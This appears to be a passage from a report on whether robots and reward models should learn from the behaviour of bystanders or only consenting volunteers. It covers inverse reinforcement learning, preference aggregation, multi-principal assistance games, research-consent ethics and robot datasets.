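The platform's users supply the behavior, and when they tap on a video, they are choosing something to watch. They may have accepted terms that let the company process their clicks. But unless they click strategically, they aren't expressing a view on what strangers should see. Their clicks still affect those strangers, as well as the people who make the videos, songs and books. For example, a musician can lose her audience because listeners who have never heard her songs clicked on someone else's.

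## The case for counting bystanders' preferences

Drivers, forum voters and video viewers already influence what machines do, mostly by accident. One response is to make that influence deliberate and fair. On this view, everyone a system affects should help set its aims, and their behavior is the most widely available evidence of what they want.

### Russell's three principles

The best-known version of this argument comes from Stuart Russell, one of the two computer scientists who introduced the IRL problem. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The first is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The second is that the machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and the third is that its "ultimate source of information" about them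 is human behavior.

These principles do not limit the humans to owners, customers or people who have signed an agreement. Read literally, they include the student who walks past a delivery robot as fully as the manager who sends it on errands.

Russell wants machines to learn from behavior because he thinks people can rarely specify an objective completely and correctly. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that a highly competent machine and imperfectly specified human preferences are together enough for a catastrophe. A machine that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to keep learning and, under certain assumptions, to let people switch it off and avoid disturbing things whose value it doesn't know. That caution helps bystanders in particular. A robot that can't tell whether anybody cares about a flowerbed will tend to go around it, even if the person who planted it isn't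 there to object.

Behavior also gives evidence about the preferences of people a survey would miss. Few students would answer a questionnaire about delivery robots, but everyone who crosses the campus has to choose a route and accept the lost time or wet shoes that come with it.

Russell calls the question of how to serve many people at once the open problem most directly relevant to moral philosophy and the social sciences. Some people have cruel preferences, some mainly want more than their neighbors have, and it is hard to compare how strongly two people want something.

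### The all-affected argument

Political philosophers have long argued that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, an idea known as the all-affected principle. One reason is fairness, since these people have to live with the result. Another is that decision-makers tend to overlook harm to people who can't object. When the robot crosses the lawn to save ten seconds, the university manager benefits, but the groundskeeper has to repair the ruts. If the reward is learned only from the manager's preferences, it may not account for the ruts.

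LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes the same pattern in AI systems generally. Developers, companies and regulators set the objectives, while the people affected often can't inspect or challenge the system. For example, predictive policing software learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where police patrolled in the past. The software then sends more patrols to the same neighborhoods, which leads to more arrests. Residents appear in the data and bear the consequences, but they have the least chance of correcting the model.

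The all-affected principle, however, doesn't quite match the group of people whose behavior was recorded. It supports counting the preferences of the groundskeeper, whom the camera never filmed, but not those of the tourist who walked past once and flew home. A defender can answer that the tourist's walk is still evidence of what other walkers want. The strongest version of the view therefore gives standing to everyone the system affects, uses bystanders' behavior as evidence of what those people want, and calls for other evidence about people the sensors miss.

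### Adding up preferences

A robot that serves many people still needs a single reward, so somebody has to combine their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out the common assumption that such a system should maximize the satisfaction of people's aggregate preferences. The simplest aggregate is a weighted sum:

robot's reward = w₁ × (person 1's reward) + w₂ × (person 2's reward) + …

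The main argument for summing people's preferences is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the people and the machine all choose consistently under uncertainty, and the machine prefers one option to another whenever all the people do, then the machine must act as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the people's utilities. Slides by Russell on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019) add the condition that people share the same beliefs about the future.

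Suppose a robot can toss a coin and give 10 points to one of two neighbors, or it can give 4 points to each. If it maximizes the payoff of whoever ends up worse off, it gives each neighbor 4, because the coin toss always leaves one with nothing. But before the toss, each neighbor can expect 5 points on average, so both prefer the coin. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, concludes more generally that any alternative to a sum can lead to a choice that is bad for everyone. (CEV is a proposal for an AI that does what people would want if they were better informed.) Someone who cares about equality might still choose 4 points each, but would then have to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

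The theorem doesn't set the weights. It allows a bystander to have a weight of zero, which amounts to leaving her out, so the case for including her has to rest on the all-affected argument.

It is hard to set fair weights from observed behavior. With β = 1, the noisy-choice formula gives a reward gap of 1.1 for a walker who goes around the lawn three times in four, and 4.6 for one who goes around 99 times in 100. In a plain sum, the second walker has about four times as much influence, though she may only be acting out of habit. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined the extreme case, a "utility monster" who gains so much more than anyone else from any resource that maximizing the sum gives it everything. An engineer can prevent this by rescaling everyone's rewards to the same total, but then a person who barely cares about the lawn has as much influence as the groundskeeper.

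Weighting people's preferences is even harder when their beliefs differ. The Future of Life Institute slides summarize a result by Critch, Russell and Desai in which the weights shift toward people whose predictions come true. Suppose one neighbor is sure that it will rain tomorrow and another is sure that it won't. Both would accept a robot that works for the first if it rains and for the second if it doesn't, since each expects to be right. A bystander never agreed to this bargain, but under this rule she could lose influence because she guessed wrong about the weather.

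### The multi-principal assistance game

Russell and his colleagues model learning from one person as an assistance game. The person knows her own reward, and the robot's job is to maximize that reward without knowing what it is. Unlike in ordinary IRL, the person may know that the robot is learning from her and act accordingly.

In an example from the same slides, a person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents. She first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. If she considers only her own step, she makes two staples, worth $1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, she loses 2 cents at first, but the robot learns that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51. A bystander who doesn't know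 that a robot is learning from her has no reason to make one of each, so she gets the worse result.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to many people with different rewards. In the version closest to the lawn example, each person first acts for herself and benefits from what she does. The robot watches them all, then acts to maximize the sum of their payoffs.

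When two people want different things from a robot, each may gain by misleading it. Suppose the robot crosses a lawn as often as the two people do on average. One wants it to cross on 10% of trips and the other on 50%. If both behave honestly, it crosses on 30%. If only the second person exaggerates, by crossing on 90% of her own trips, the average rises to the 50% she wants. Fickinger and colleagues show that, for a widely used family of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods, a computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration.

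It is hard to design a procedure in which nobody can ever gain by acting strategically. Roughly, a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that any such procedure must limit the robot to two possible outcomes, let one person decide, or choose at random between procedures of these two kinds.

Fortunately, misleading the robot has a cost. The person who crosses on 90% of her trips often walks a route she likes less. Each person therefore tries to maximize:

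k × (her reward from her own behavior) + (her expected reward from the robot's behavior)

Here k is the importance of her own behavior to her, relative to the robot's.

Suppose three housemates share a cooking robot. Each cooks and eats one dish, and then the robot makes the dish that most of them cooked, breaking ties at random. One housemate values the three possible dishes at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the others cooks her second choice, and the other cooks her third. If she cooks her favorite, the three dishes tie, and the robot's dish is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she cooks her second choice, that dish wins and is worth 0.4. When k is 0, only the robot's dish counts, so she does better by misleading the robot. When k is 1, the dish she cooks counts too, and she does better by cooking her favorite, which is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 in total, compared with 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80 for her second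 choice. Fickinger and colleagues prove that under this voting rule, the share of possible preferences that give a person a reason to mislead falls from a third when k is 0 to a ninth when k is 1.

Honesty is always best if k is large enough. Suppose that each person makes one choice and that every option is worth a whole number of points, from 0 to M. A misleading choice loses a person at least k points, and the robot's choice can't bring her more than M, so nobody gains by misleading the robot if k is greater than M. This condition is hard to meet. In a simulation on a small grid, k had to be above about 100 before the strategic person did best by being honest. A real robot might act for years on the evidence of one walk, which would make k small for anyone who knew the robot would do this.

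Bystanders who don't know about the robot have no reason to mislead it. Fickinger and colleagues note that the users who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay knew they were training a system, and argue that Tay wouldn't have been corrupted if it had learned from people's work accounts, where profanity has consequences. Bystanders' honesty is an advantage of learning from them, though they may become less honest if they are told about the robot.

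### The compromise nobody demonstrates

The best option for a group may be nobody's favorite. In an example from the same paper, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, compared with 0.6 for each of the others. But the first person always picks the first option and the second always picks the third, so a robot that only watches them never sees anyone choose the middle one.

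In an earlier paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) prove that a robot can find one person's best option by watching her if she always chooses it. If the robot watches several such people, it may settle permanently on an inferior option. Their remedy is for the robot to give people control in turn and carry out a person's choice only if she hasn't picked it before, so that she also has to reveal her second and third choices.

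This works for people who have agreed to take turns operating a robot. Passers-by mostly show only their favorite route, unless it is closed that day.

### Like-minded teachers

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, deal with disagreement by assuming that it is superficial. In their model, person i weighs the features of each option by:

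wᵢ = w* + noise

Everyone shares the weights w*, and each person's own weights differ from them by random noise. Each person does what is best by her own weights, while the robot tries to do well by w*. For the lawn, this means all the walkers want basically the same balance between saving time and sparing the grass.

Their main result concerns IRL methods that match the average features of everyone's behavior, like the one used on the pedestrians around the parking lot. Given enough people and long enough recordings, a robot using such a method does about as well as if it picked one person at random and behaved like her. Under fairly weak assumptions about the noise, that isn't far from the best possible, although the gap can grow with the number of features. In the worst case, no method can do better, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a case in which people choose each of three options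 exactly a third of the time, although one is better by the shared weights, so it's impossible to tell from the data which one is better.

Noothigattu and colleagues do better when people make a single choice and the noise has a known bell-curve shape. They simulated 500 people choosing between one balanced option and two extreme ones. The balanced option was best by the shared weights, but in the harder cases noise led most people to choose an extreme one. Their method found the balanced option every time across a wide range of settings, including many where it wasn't the most popular choice. If the assumption holds, a robot could learn that a track along the edge of the lawn is the best compromise even though few people take it.

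One defense of the assumption uses an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Speakers of a language share its grammar but make slips, and people may likewise share moral rules that they follow imperfectly. This is plausible for a rule against trampling flowerbeds, but much less so for the preferences of a wheelchair user who needs the path clear and a cyclist who wants to ride fast along it. Their preferences differ because their needs do, and a robot that treats the difference as noise loses the most important information.

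Noothigattu and colleagues accept that combining people's rewards may not produce a coherent result if those rewards differ wildly. In their ethics statement, they also warn that learning from people whose values aren't centered on a reasonable moral system may lead to undesirable behavior, and they call for care in selecting teachers. When the teachers are bystanders, the selection may depend on little more than who happens to walk past.

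### A cooking game with two groups

Even if people don't all share one reward, members of a group might have similar ones. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether IRL could learn a difference in altruism between two groups. They recruited 300 adults in the United States through three online platforms, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The players agreed to take part in a study and received about $2 for ten minutes, regardless of their scores.

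Each player ran one of two kitchens in a video game and earned 10 points for every onion soup she delivered in a 60-second round. A computer program ran the other kitchen, but she didn't know this. In the first round, her onions were close to the stove. The other cook had much further to walk and signaled for help whenever it passed the bridge between the kitchens empty-handed. She could leave an onion on the bridge, but this took time away from her own soups.

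In the first round, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White players gave away 0.14. In the second round, the players moved to the worse kitchen, where the program helped half of them. In the third round, they returned to the better kitchen. Those who had received help gave away about twice as many onions as before, while the others hardly changed. The difference between Latino and White players was statistically significant only in the first round.

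The researchers trained on first-round data, which they split into 2,958 episodes. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when she put it in her own pot or on the bridge. Players gave the onion away in 476 episodes. The researchers used IRL to learn a separate reward from each group's episodes, based on features such as whether the other cook had an onion. They also learned one reward from only the episodes in which players shared and another from only those in which they didn't.

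To compare these rewards, the researchers divided the average reward along a sharing route by the average reward along a cooking route. The ratio was higher for the reward learned from Latino players than for the one learned from White players, and both ratios fell between the two extremes. The researchers then built six new kitchens. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in some of them and more steps in others. The reward learned from Latino players gave the higher ratio in all six, without further training.

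The last test replaced onions with money. At each step, a program could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer program. The researchers manually matched having money to having onions and reused the values learned in the game. For every point a program earned for having money itself, it earned 0.27 points for the other program having some if its reward was learned from Latino players, and 0.08 if it was learned from White players. The program whose reward was learned from Latino players donated more often. No people played this donation game, so the test doesn't show whether the two groups would differ in it, as Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge.

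The experiment shows that IRL can learn a difference between two group averages and apply it in new situations. But group membership is a weak guide to how much an individual shares. The published averages and spreads imply that the Latino or White label explains only about 4% of the variance in sharing. Men shared more than women, and that difference was about twice as large as the one between the two cultural groups. Men also made up 48% of the Latino players but only 22% of the White players. The researchers still found a difference between the cultural groups after controlling for gender, but they could have divided the same players by gender instead and learned a male reward and a female one.

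The players were also recruited volunteers who stated their own background. A sensor in the street records people who have not stated theirs, so a system would have to guess their group from their looks, language or neighborhood.

### Learned stereotypes

In the University of Washington (2025) announcement of the results, the senior researcher, Rajesh Rao, suggests that a company could tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. The obvious objection is that this builds group stereotypes into machines. A household robot tuned this way would act more generously for a Latino family than for a White one, based on how 110 strangers handled onions in the study. Whatever the robot gave away would also come from the family, since it has nothing of its own to give.

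A learned reward can also exaggerate a stereotype. The Latino players shared about 1.7 times as much as the White players, but the learned values carried into the donation game differed more than threefold.

Oliveira and colleagues accept that a system may learn prejudice and discrimination from the people around it. They propose filtering what it learns from and what it does. They also point out that people can inspect a reward built from named features, unlike the workings of a large neural network. An engineer who sees 0.27 next to 0.08 can at least ask whether the difference is justified.

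Another reply is that a single reward for everybody isn't neutral either. Pooling all 300 players would have given an average of about 0.18 onions per soup, closer to the White average because there were more White players. The best reply is that a robot could use the group's reward only as a first guess and revise it as it learns about the family it serves, which fits Russell's idea of a machine that stays uncertain. But the group label explains 4% of the variance, so it is a weak first guess, and the robot might do as well without it.

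### Being counted and having a say

A voter knows that a vote is taking place and can decide what to support, argue with others and change her mind, but a person whose walk a camera records may do none of this. The designers choose whose behavior to record, what to treat as a preference and how to combine the results. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's preferences moves the moral questions into these design choices, where they are often harder to see.

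The main example is a program that has to decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from a social media platform. The picture is an important record of war, but it also shows a naked child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, who is still alive. If the program just added up preferences, hers would be one among millions, although she has a stake in the decision that nobody else has.

Defenders can reply that people whose behavior isn't counted often have no other influence on the reward. The delivery robot will have some reward in any case, and if walkers' preferences don't count, that reward will reflect only what the manager wants. The university could also count people's behavior and give them a say, for instance by publishing the learned reward and letting anyone who uses the lawn challenge it.

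This is a good reply, but it conflicts with the earlier argument that bystanders are honest. Their behavior is reliable evidence partly because they don't know it counts, but they can't have a say unless they know. If the university announced that every walk across the grass was a vote for allowing robots there, people with strong views might choose their routes strategically. The extra walking would discourage some of them, and ordinary elections have strategic voters too. Still, a designer who wants both honest behavior and informed consent can't expect to get both in full.

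### Who counts depends on the decision

The case for counting bystanders is stronger if it doesn't require counting everyone's preferences on every question. LaCroix uses the word "principal" more broadly than it is used here, to include people whom a system affects, and argues that who the principals are depends on the context. A system can serve one group well and another badly, so asking whether it is aligned with human values in general isn't useful. As the number of people grows, they soon have no specific preferences that they all share. A general-purpose chatbot faces this difficulty, but AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, avoids most of it because its task is narrow and few people have a direct stake in it.

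On campus, the manager and the recipients could decide where the robot delivers parcels. The groundskeeper and the people who use the lawn would have a say in whether it may cross the grass, and pedestrians would have a say in how closely it may pass them. The tourist's walk could still serve as evidence about pedestrians, but her own preferences would have no weight after she flew home. This division also limits strangers' influence over matters that don't concern them.

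LaCroix doesn't think better algorithms can draw these lines, and looks instead to institutions such as public consultation, independent audits and ways to contest a system's decisions. Even a procedure everyone accepts as fair wouldn't be enough. People might agree on how close a robot may come, but the engineers might still write a reward that doesn't match what people meant, and everyone else might lack the information to notice. Somebody also has to decide which questions affect whom, and on this campus that would probably be the manager.

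## The case for leaving out people who did not agree

The university could switch off the camera and recruit volunteers instead of working out how much weight each passer-by deserves. The volunteers would know that a robot was learning from them and would show it where to drive. On this view, only people who agreed to teach a system should shape its reward. The robot could still be careful around everyone else if the volunteers taught it to be, but it would not learn from anyone's walk to class.

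Defenders of this view can argue that learning from people without asking uses them, that it puts their data to a purpose they never had in mind, or that people who don't know they are teaching can't correct mistakes. These arguments are worth separating because they apply to different groups of people.

### Using people without asking

Immanuel Kant argued that we should treat people as ends in themselves, never merely as means. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* traces medical researchers' duty to ask for consent back to this idea, since respecting people's worth involves respecting the choices they make knowingly and freely. Applied to a learned reward, the argument has three premises:

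- It is wrong to use someone merely as a means to other people's ends.
- A developer who learns a reward from someone's behavior, without her agreement, uses her in this way.
- Her informed agreement would make the use acceptable, but she hasn't given it.

*Surrogate consent to non-beneficial research* explains why agreement matters. A person who freely joins a study that won't benefit her uses herself as a means to others' ends, so the researchers do not wrong her by using her that way.

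The argument applies even when no one is harmed. The textbook *Bit by Bit* notes that research ethicists worry about people's autonomy even in completely benign studies. The tourist who flew home therefore has the same complaint as the student who shares the path with the robot every day, even though the all-affected principle gave the tourist no claim.

The argument is weakest where it relies on the word "merely" in Kant's rule. Someone who looks out of the window to see whether passers-by are carrying umbrellas uses them as a weather forecast, and nobody minds. *Ethical aspects of vulnerability in research* discusses the idea that some research uses people only partially, as everyday dealings do, and that nobody sees those dealings as a violation of human dignity. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* adds that Kant required only that a person could consent, not that she does. Most of the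 walkers could easily have agreed to let a robot copy their routes. A defender can answer that nobody can agree to something hidden from her, but that objection applies to a concealed camera, not to one with a large sign next to it. On this reading, Kant's rule may require a sign telling people about the camera rather than their signed consent.

### Subjects and bystanders in research

Medical research is a good test of this argument, because researchers need consent from the people they study but often not from people nearby. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, defends the difference. Researchers use their subjects as a means, so they must normally get consent before exposing them to substantial risks. Walen argues that they need consent from bystanders less often, because they put bystanders at risk without using them. Suppose researchers infect a volunteer to study a disease,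 and she might pass it on to a passenger on the bus. The study can't happen without volunteers, but it would go just as well without the passenger.

The same test puts the people around the lawn in a surprising order.

| Person | Does the project depend on people like this? | What might happen to them |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer in the infection study | yes | illness |
| Passenger on the bus | no | illness |
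| Student whom the camera filmed | yes | a robot in her way |
| Groundskeeper, never filmed | no | ruts to repair |

This report calls a person watched by a learning system a bystander, but in Walen's terms she is closer to a subject, and the groundskeeper is the one who resembles the passenger.

US rules usually allow research on people who haven't consented only if the risk is minimal, roughly no greater than in daily life. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that the rules set no specific limit on the risks to bystanders and don't require their consent. It cites Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds this difference hard to square with the apparent moral equality of subjects and bystanders. One remedy would be to give unwilling bystanders the same protection as unwilling subjects. Another would be to hold research to the standard of reasonable risk that US courts apply to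 other activities. The student on the lawn has a claim because she is being used, if Walen is right, or regardless of which group she belongs to, if Lynch is right.

Her claim may still be small. Walen's argument concerns substantial risks, and recording someone's route rarely poses one. The US rules for federally supported research on people, in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), exempt the observation of public behavior if, for example, researchers record it in a way that doesn't readily reveal who anyone is. They also exempt new research on identifiable information that is already public. Forum votes and the numbered tracks from the campus intersection would probably qualify.

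These exemptions are evidence that some uses of a person don't require her consent, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. HHS tells review boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn, such as effects on public policy. That is reasonable for a study that ends in a published paper. But developers learn a reward in order to apply it, so a review board would ignore its main effects on people.

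SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS, draws a distinction that fits learning systems better. Under its *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), people don't become research subjects if investigators collect data about them solely to assess their exposure to risk, because the aim isn't to create generalizable knowledge. A robot that tracks a pedestrian only to avoid hitting her uses data in a similar way. If the developer keeps the tracking data to learn how closely robots may pass pedestrians in general, she is much more like a subject. The argument about means is therefore an objection to learning from strangers, not to sensing them.

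### Data given for one purpose

A patient who tells her doctor how much she drinks expects him to use this to treat her. If he passes it on to her employer, he goes beyond what she agreed to, even though she told him freely. Under the purpose argument, the same limit applies to learned rewards. Someone who provides information for one purpose permits only uses close to that purpose, and teaching a machine what to aim for usually isn't close, so the developer must ask again or leave the data out.

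General-purpose AI makes the problem worse. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) explains that developers used to need labeled data for each task, so brain recordings of seizures were used to train seizure models. Developers can now adapt a general-purpose model trained on the same recordings to many other uses, including some nobody could have foreseen when the patients agreed. Forum votes on technical answers have been reused in a similar way and can now affect a chatbot's moral judgments.

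The fact that a forum's vote totals are public doesn't settle what a company may do with them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) proposes that US states restrict the use of publicly available personal data to purposes compatible with the context in which people disclosed it, and lists model training among the uses of concern. A reader who votes for an answer about gardening discloses her opinion to other gardeners, so training a reward model on her vote may not be compatible with that context.

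This argument covers fewer people than the argument about means. It has little force for Google Maps drivers, because Google tells them it uses their trips to improve navigation. It hardly applies to the walkers, who weren't giving information to anyone. A company can also get around it by asking for permission in very broad terms. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) notes that the legal version of the principle is also somewhat flexible.

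### Lessons that nobody can correct

The correction argument is that a reward learned from unwitting teachers will contain errors that willing teachers would have caught. Behavior is ambiguous, so a developer will sometimes misread it. The person who acted knows best what she meant, but she can't point out the mistake if she doesn't know that anyone is learning from her.

Suppose the grass was wet on the day the camera filmed 100 walkers, and 40 of the 75 who went around would have cut across on a dry day. With β = 1, the robot learns a reward gap of 1.1 in favor of going around. On dry ground, 35 of the 100 would go around and the gap would be ln(35/65), or about −0.6, so the robot should prefer to cross. Volunteers who saw the robot making long detours around dry grass could explain that they had only been avoiding mud. The walkers might notice the detours too, but they would have no reason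 to connect them with their own behavior.

SACHRP uses similar reasoning about risk. It asks review boards to take responsibility for people whom a study may expose to danger without their knowledge, because those people can't protect themselves.

But if the problem is that people don't know, the university could tell them. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* reports that many people want to know whether they are taking part in research even when their consent isn't required, and suggests that telling them is a way to respect them. The university could put up a sign and let people challenge the learned reward, as defenders of counting also suggest. Some people might then walk differently to influence the reward, but the university wouldn't have to discard anyone's data.

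People who consent may also be unable to correct the reward. A paid rater who compares chatbot answers for an afternoon and never sees the finished chatbot is no better placed to correct it than the walkers are. The correction argument therefore supports giving people feedback and a way to respond, whether or not they consented. It supports excluding them only where a developer can't or won't provide both.

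### People learn from strangers too

A new student sees everyone walking around the campus lawn instead of across it, and does the same. She learns how loudly to talk in the library and which side of the stairs to use by watching people who never agreed to teach her. Nobody thinks she has wronged them. If that is right, it isn't obvious why a developer should need permission for a robot to learn the same way.

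The same comparison comes up in arguments about copyright, where *Position* (2026) responds to the claim that training a model is equivalent to human learning and so infringes nobody's rights. Defenders of training often cite a case about Google Books, in which the court allowed copying because the search index it made possible led readers to the original books. According to *Position*, generative AI is different because its products can replace the originals and because a market now exists for licensing works as training data. This reply works for some bystanders, such as people whose forum answers train a chatbot that may then draw readers away from the forum, but a robot that learns to stay off the grass takes nothing from the people who walked around it.

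A better reply is that learning among people is mutual. The new student learns from the others, but they can also see her, disapprove of her and tell her that she has misunderstood. She has to live by the rule she learns, and others will learn it from her. A company that films the lawn from a pole has no such relationship with the walkers. This difference is real, but it points toward making companies answerable to the people they learn from, and companies could be answerable without asking each person for permission.

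Location also matters. The British Psychological Society's 2010 code, which Wits' *Guidelines for data collection via observational methods* (2024) quotes, allows observation without consent only where people would expect strangers to observe them. It adds that people may believe they are unobserved even in a normally public space. A lawn in the middle of a campus meets this standard more easily than a bench behind the library, and a private kitchen doesn't meet it. Someone who expects strangers to see her may still not expect a company to learn from her, but she has less reason to object than someone filmed at home.

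The practical objection is that nobody could ask everyone for consent. For *Walking with Robots* (2026), researchers filmed cleaning robots at an airport to see how people spontaneously moved around them, and recorded many hundreds of passers-by. The researchers say asking for consent would have been very difficult. A person who has just signed a form about a robot would also probably not walk past it spontaneously. The researchers got permission from the airport authority and consent from the cleaning staff who guided them, wore signs saying they were recording for research, and blurred faces in the published extracts.

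A defender of exclusion can argue that the difficulty of asking people for consent doesn't justify using their behavior without it, just as being unable to find a car's owner doesn't entitle someone to borrow the car. This argument is fair when the person loses something or faces a serious risk. The comparison seems strained when a system learns from a stranger's path across an airport hall.

### Scale, permanence and profit

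Defenders of exclusion also argue that machine learning differs from ordinary watching because it works on a vast scale, keeps its records and makes money for companies.

Scale matters to the people a system affects. The new student copies a few dozen others and influences a few more, whereas Google learned one set of road rewards from 110 million trips and used it to direct drivers everywhere. That scale is a good reason for public control over what companies do with learned rewards, but it does little to justify giving each driver a veto. Consent belongs to individuals, and each individual's part gets smaller as the scale grows. A driver who supplied one trip in 110 million has less claim to have directed the system than a walker who was one of 100.

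Permanence is a stronger point, because a recording can outlast everyone's memory. The consent form for *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for teaching robots to handle objects near people, warns participants that anyone may redistribute the public release. Participants have a right to withdraw, but copies that strangers have already made would be hard to recall. For people who never agreed, the obvious remedy is to delete the footage soon after training. The learned reward would remain, and whether a developer can remove a person's influence from it is a separate question.

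Commercial use bothers many people, perhaps because they see it as profiting from unpaid work. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed AI practitioners and the public about whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent. It suggests that practitioners may find contacting rights holders burdensome, while members of the public may not think better products make up for companies profiting from unpaid work. But a street vendor who watches where crowds gather also profits from strangers, and nobody expects her to pay them. If the problem is lack of payment, a company could pay people, or pay a tax, without asking each of them for permission. The complaint about profit also wouldn't apply to a robot run by a public hospital.

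These replies are strongest together, for instance against a company that permanently stores footage of identifiable people and sells what it learns. They are weak against the university's robot if it learns from anonymous tracks and then deletes them.

### Collecting data only from people who agree

A developer who accepts the case for leaving out people who did not agree can hire raters to compare answers, ask people to demonstrate a task, or let users opt in to sharing their data. Several recent robot datasets were collected this way. The question of consent is the same whether a developer uses these datasets to learn a reward or to copy people's movements directly.

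*HABIT* kept data showing a participant only after that person had signed a form describing the five cameras, the data they would record and the risks. For *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a company had workers film their own jobs, and each worker agreed to let developers use the recordings to train and evaluate AI and robotics systems. The company used no third-party footage.

Other people get into such recordings anyway. *Ego-OSCAR* (2026) contains 1,462 sessions of video from head-mounted cameras, mostly of household tasks such as cooking and laundry. Everyone who wore a camera consented, and the owner of each space gave permission, but household members and visitors still appear. Before release, the researchers use software to blur faces and screens. The consequences for people recorded this way can be serious. In *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research*,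 one participant worried that a study's location tracker could create legal risks for undocumented people traveling with the wearer.

Blurring a visitor's face protects her identity but doesn't stop a system from learning from her. *HABIT* also blurs faces, and it describes body outline, clothing and gesture as the main things a system learns from its videos. A visitor with a blurred face still shows a robot how near people stand to a hot stove. To leave her out, the developer would have to cut every stretch of video in which she affects what happens.

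Leaving out people who did not agree could discard a lot of data in busy places. The study at the campus intersection analyzed pedestrians three at a time. If nine in ten pedestrians had agreed, independently of one another, all three would have agreed in about 73% of the groups (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If half had agreed, one group in eight would have been usable.

Many developers therefore film everyone and let people opt out. For *HUI360* (2026), a dataset recorded from a robot in a building, the researchers emailed all the employees, put up posters near the robot and removed people from the recordings on request. They found those people with facial recognition software and checked the results by hand. This is a sensible way to honor a request, but people who want to be left out must first let the researchers identify them, and people who never noticed the posters stay in the recordings.

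Even signed consent may be less free than it looks. *IndEgo* (2025), a dataset of industrial work, obtained informed consent from its participants, but its ethics statement acknowledges that the employer-employee relationship intensifies concerns about surveillance and autonomy. A worker may not feel able to refuse when her manager hands her a camera. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) adds that people who agree to AI training may be authorizing systems that later restrict their own options. A worker who films herself doing her job may be teaching a robot that will later compete with her for it, and she cannot know that when she agrees.

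## The case for protecting bystanders without obeying them

A robot that learned only from volunteers will still meet people who never volunteered, and leaving their behavior out of its reward doesn't determine how it should treat them. The third position is that a bystander's interests limit what a system may do, but her wishes do not set its goals.

People already protect strangers without obeying them. A taxi passenger chooses the destination, and the pedestrians along the route have no say in it. The driver still may not hit them, or block a hospital entrance to save the passenger a minute. The driver owes them this protection without any signed agreement and without having to find out where they would like the taxi to go.

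### Interests as limits on action

In this argument, an interest is something that makes a person's own life go better or worse, such as her safety, her privacy or being able to get to class, while a preference can be about anything, including the robot's color or what the neighbors order.

The manager is entitled to choose the robot's errands, even if a passer-by would prefer different ones, but not to put the passer-by in danger. If an engineer adds everyone's preferences together, strangers get some control over the errands, and enough deliveries can outweigh a stranger's safety. Limits on the danger the robot may pose to bystanders protect them without giving them a say in its errands.

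Limits on the robot's behavior also protect people its sensors missed. A limit on damaging the grass, for example, protects the groundskeeper. But if it was wrong to learn from the tourist's walk without asking, such limits don't correct that wrong. A defender would have to add that people have an interest in not teaching a machine without knowing it, which restores much of the case for leaving them out of the learning.

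### Blocking a harm and steering the system

Suppose the robot can save time by waiting on a wheelchair ramp. Each of 200 parcel recipients gains 1 point, and a student who needs the ramp loses 50. Waiting there raises the total by 150 points, so a robot that maximizes the sum does so. An engineer could give the student more weight, but with enough recipients the robot would still wait on the ramp.

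Under a limit, the engineer removes every plan that blocks the ramp, whether 200 or 20,000 people are waiting for parcels, and the robot chooses the best remaining plan for its principals. If the student wants the robot to bring her lunch, a limit doesn't help her, whereas a sum would give her wish some weight. A limit also lets the groundskeeper keep the robot off wet grass without letting him make it carry his tools.

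A bystander can't have a veto over everything she dislikes. If 100 people cross the lawn in a day, and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting to robots there, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the robot could hardly ever work there. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which harms count and how large they must be.

Setting the limits requires some of the weighing that limits seemed to avoid. Every moving robot has some chance of hitting someone, and a speed limit of 6 kilometers per hour instead of 3 trades a little safety for faster deliveries. Defenders can answer that people make this trade-off once and in public, as they do with speed limits for cars, and that the robot doesn't make it again on each trip according to who is waiting. That seems right, but the position then depends heavily on who sets the limits.

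### What an unbroken vase shows

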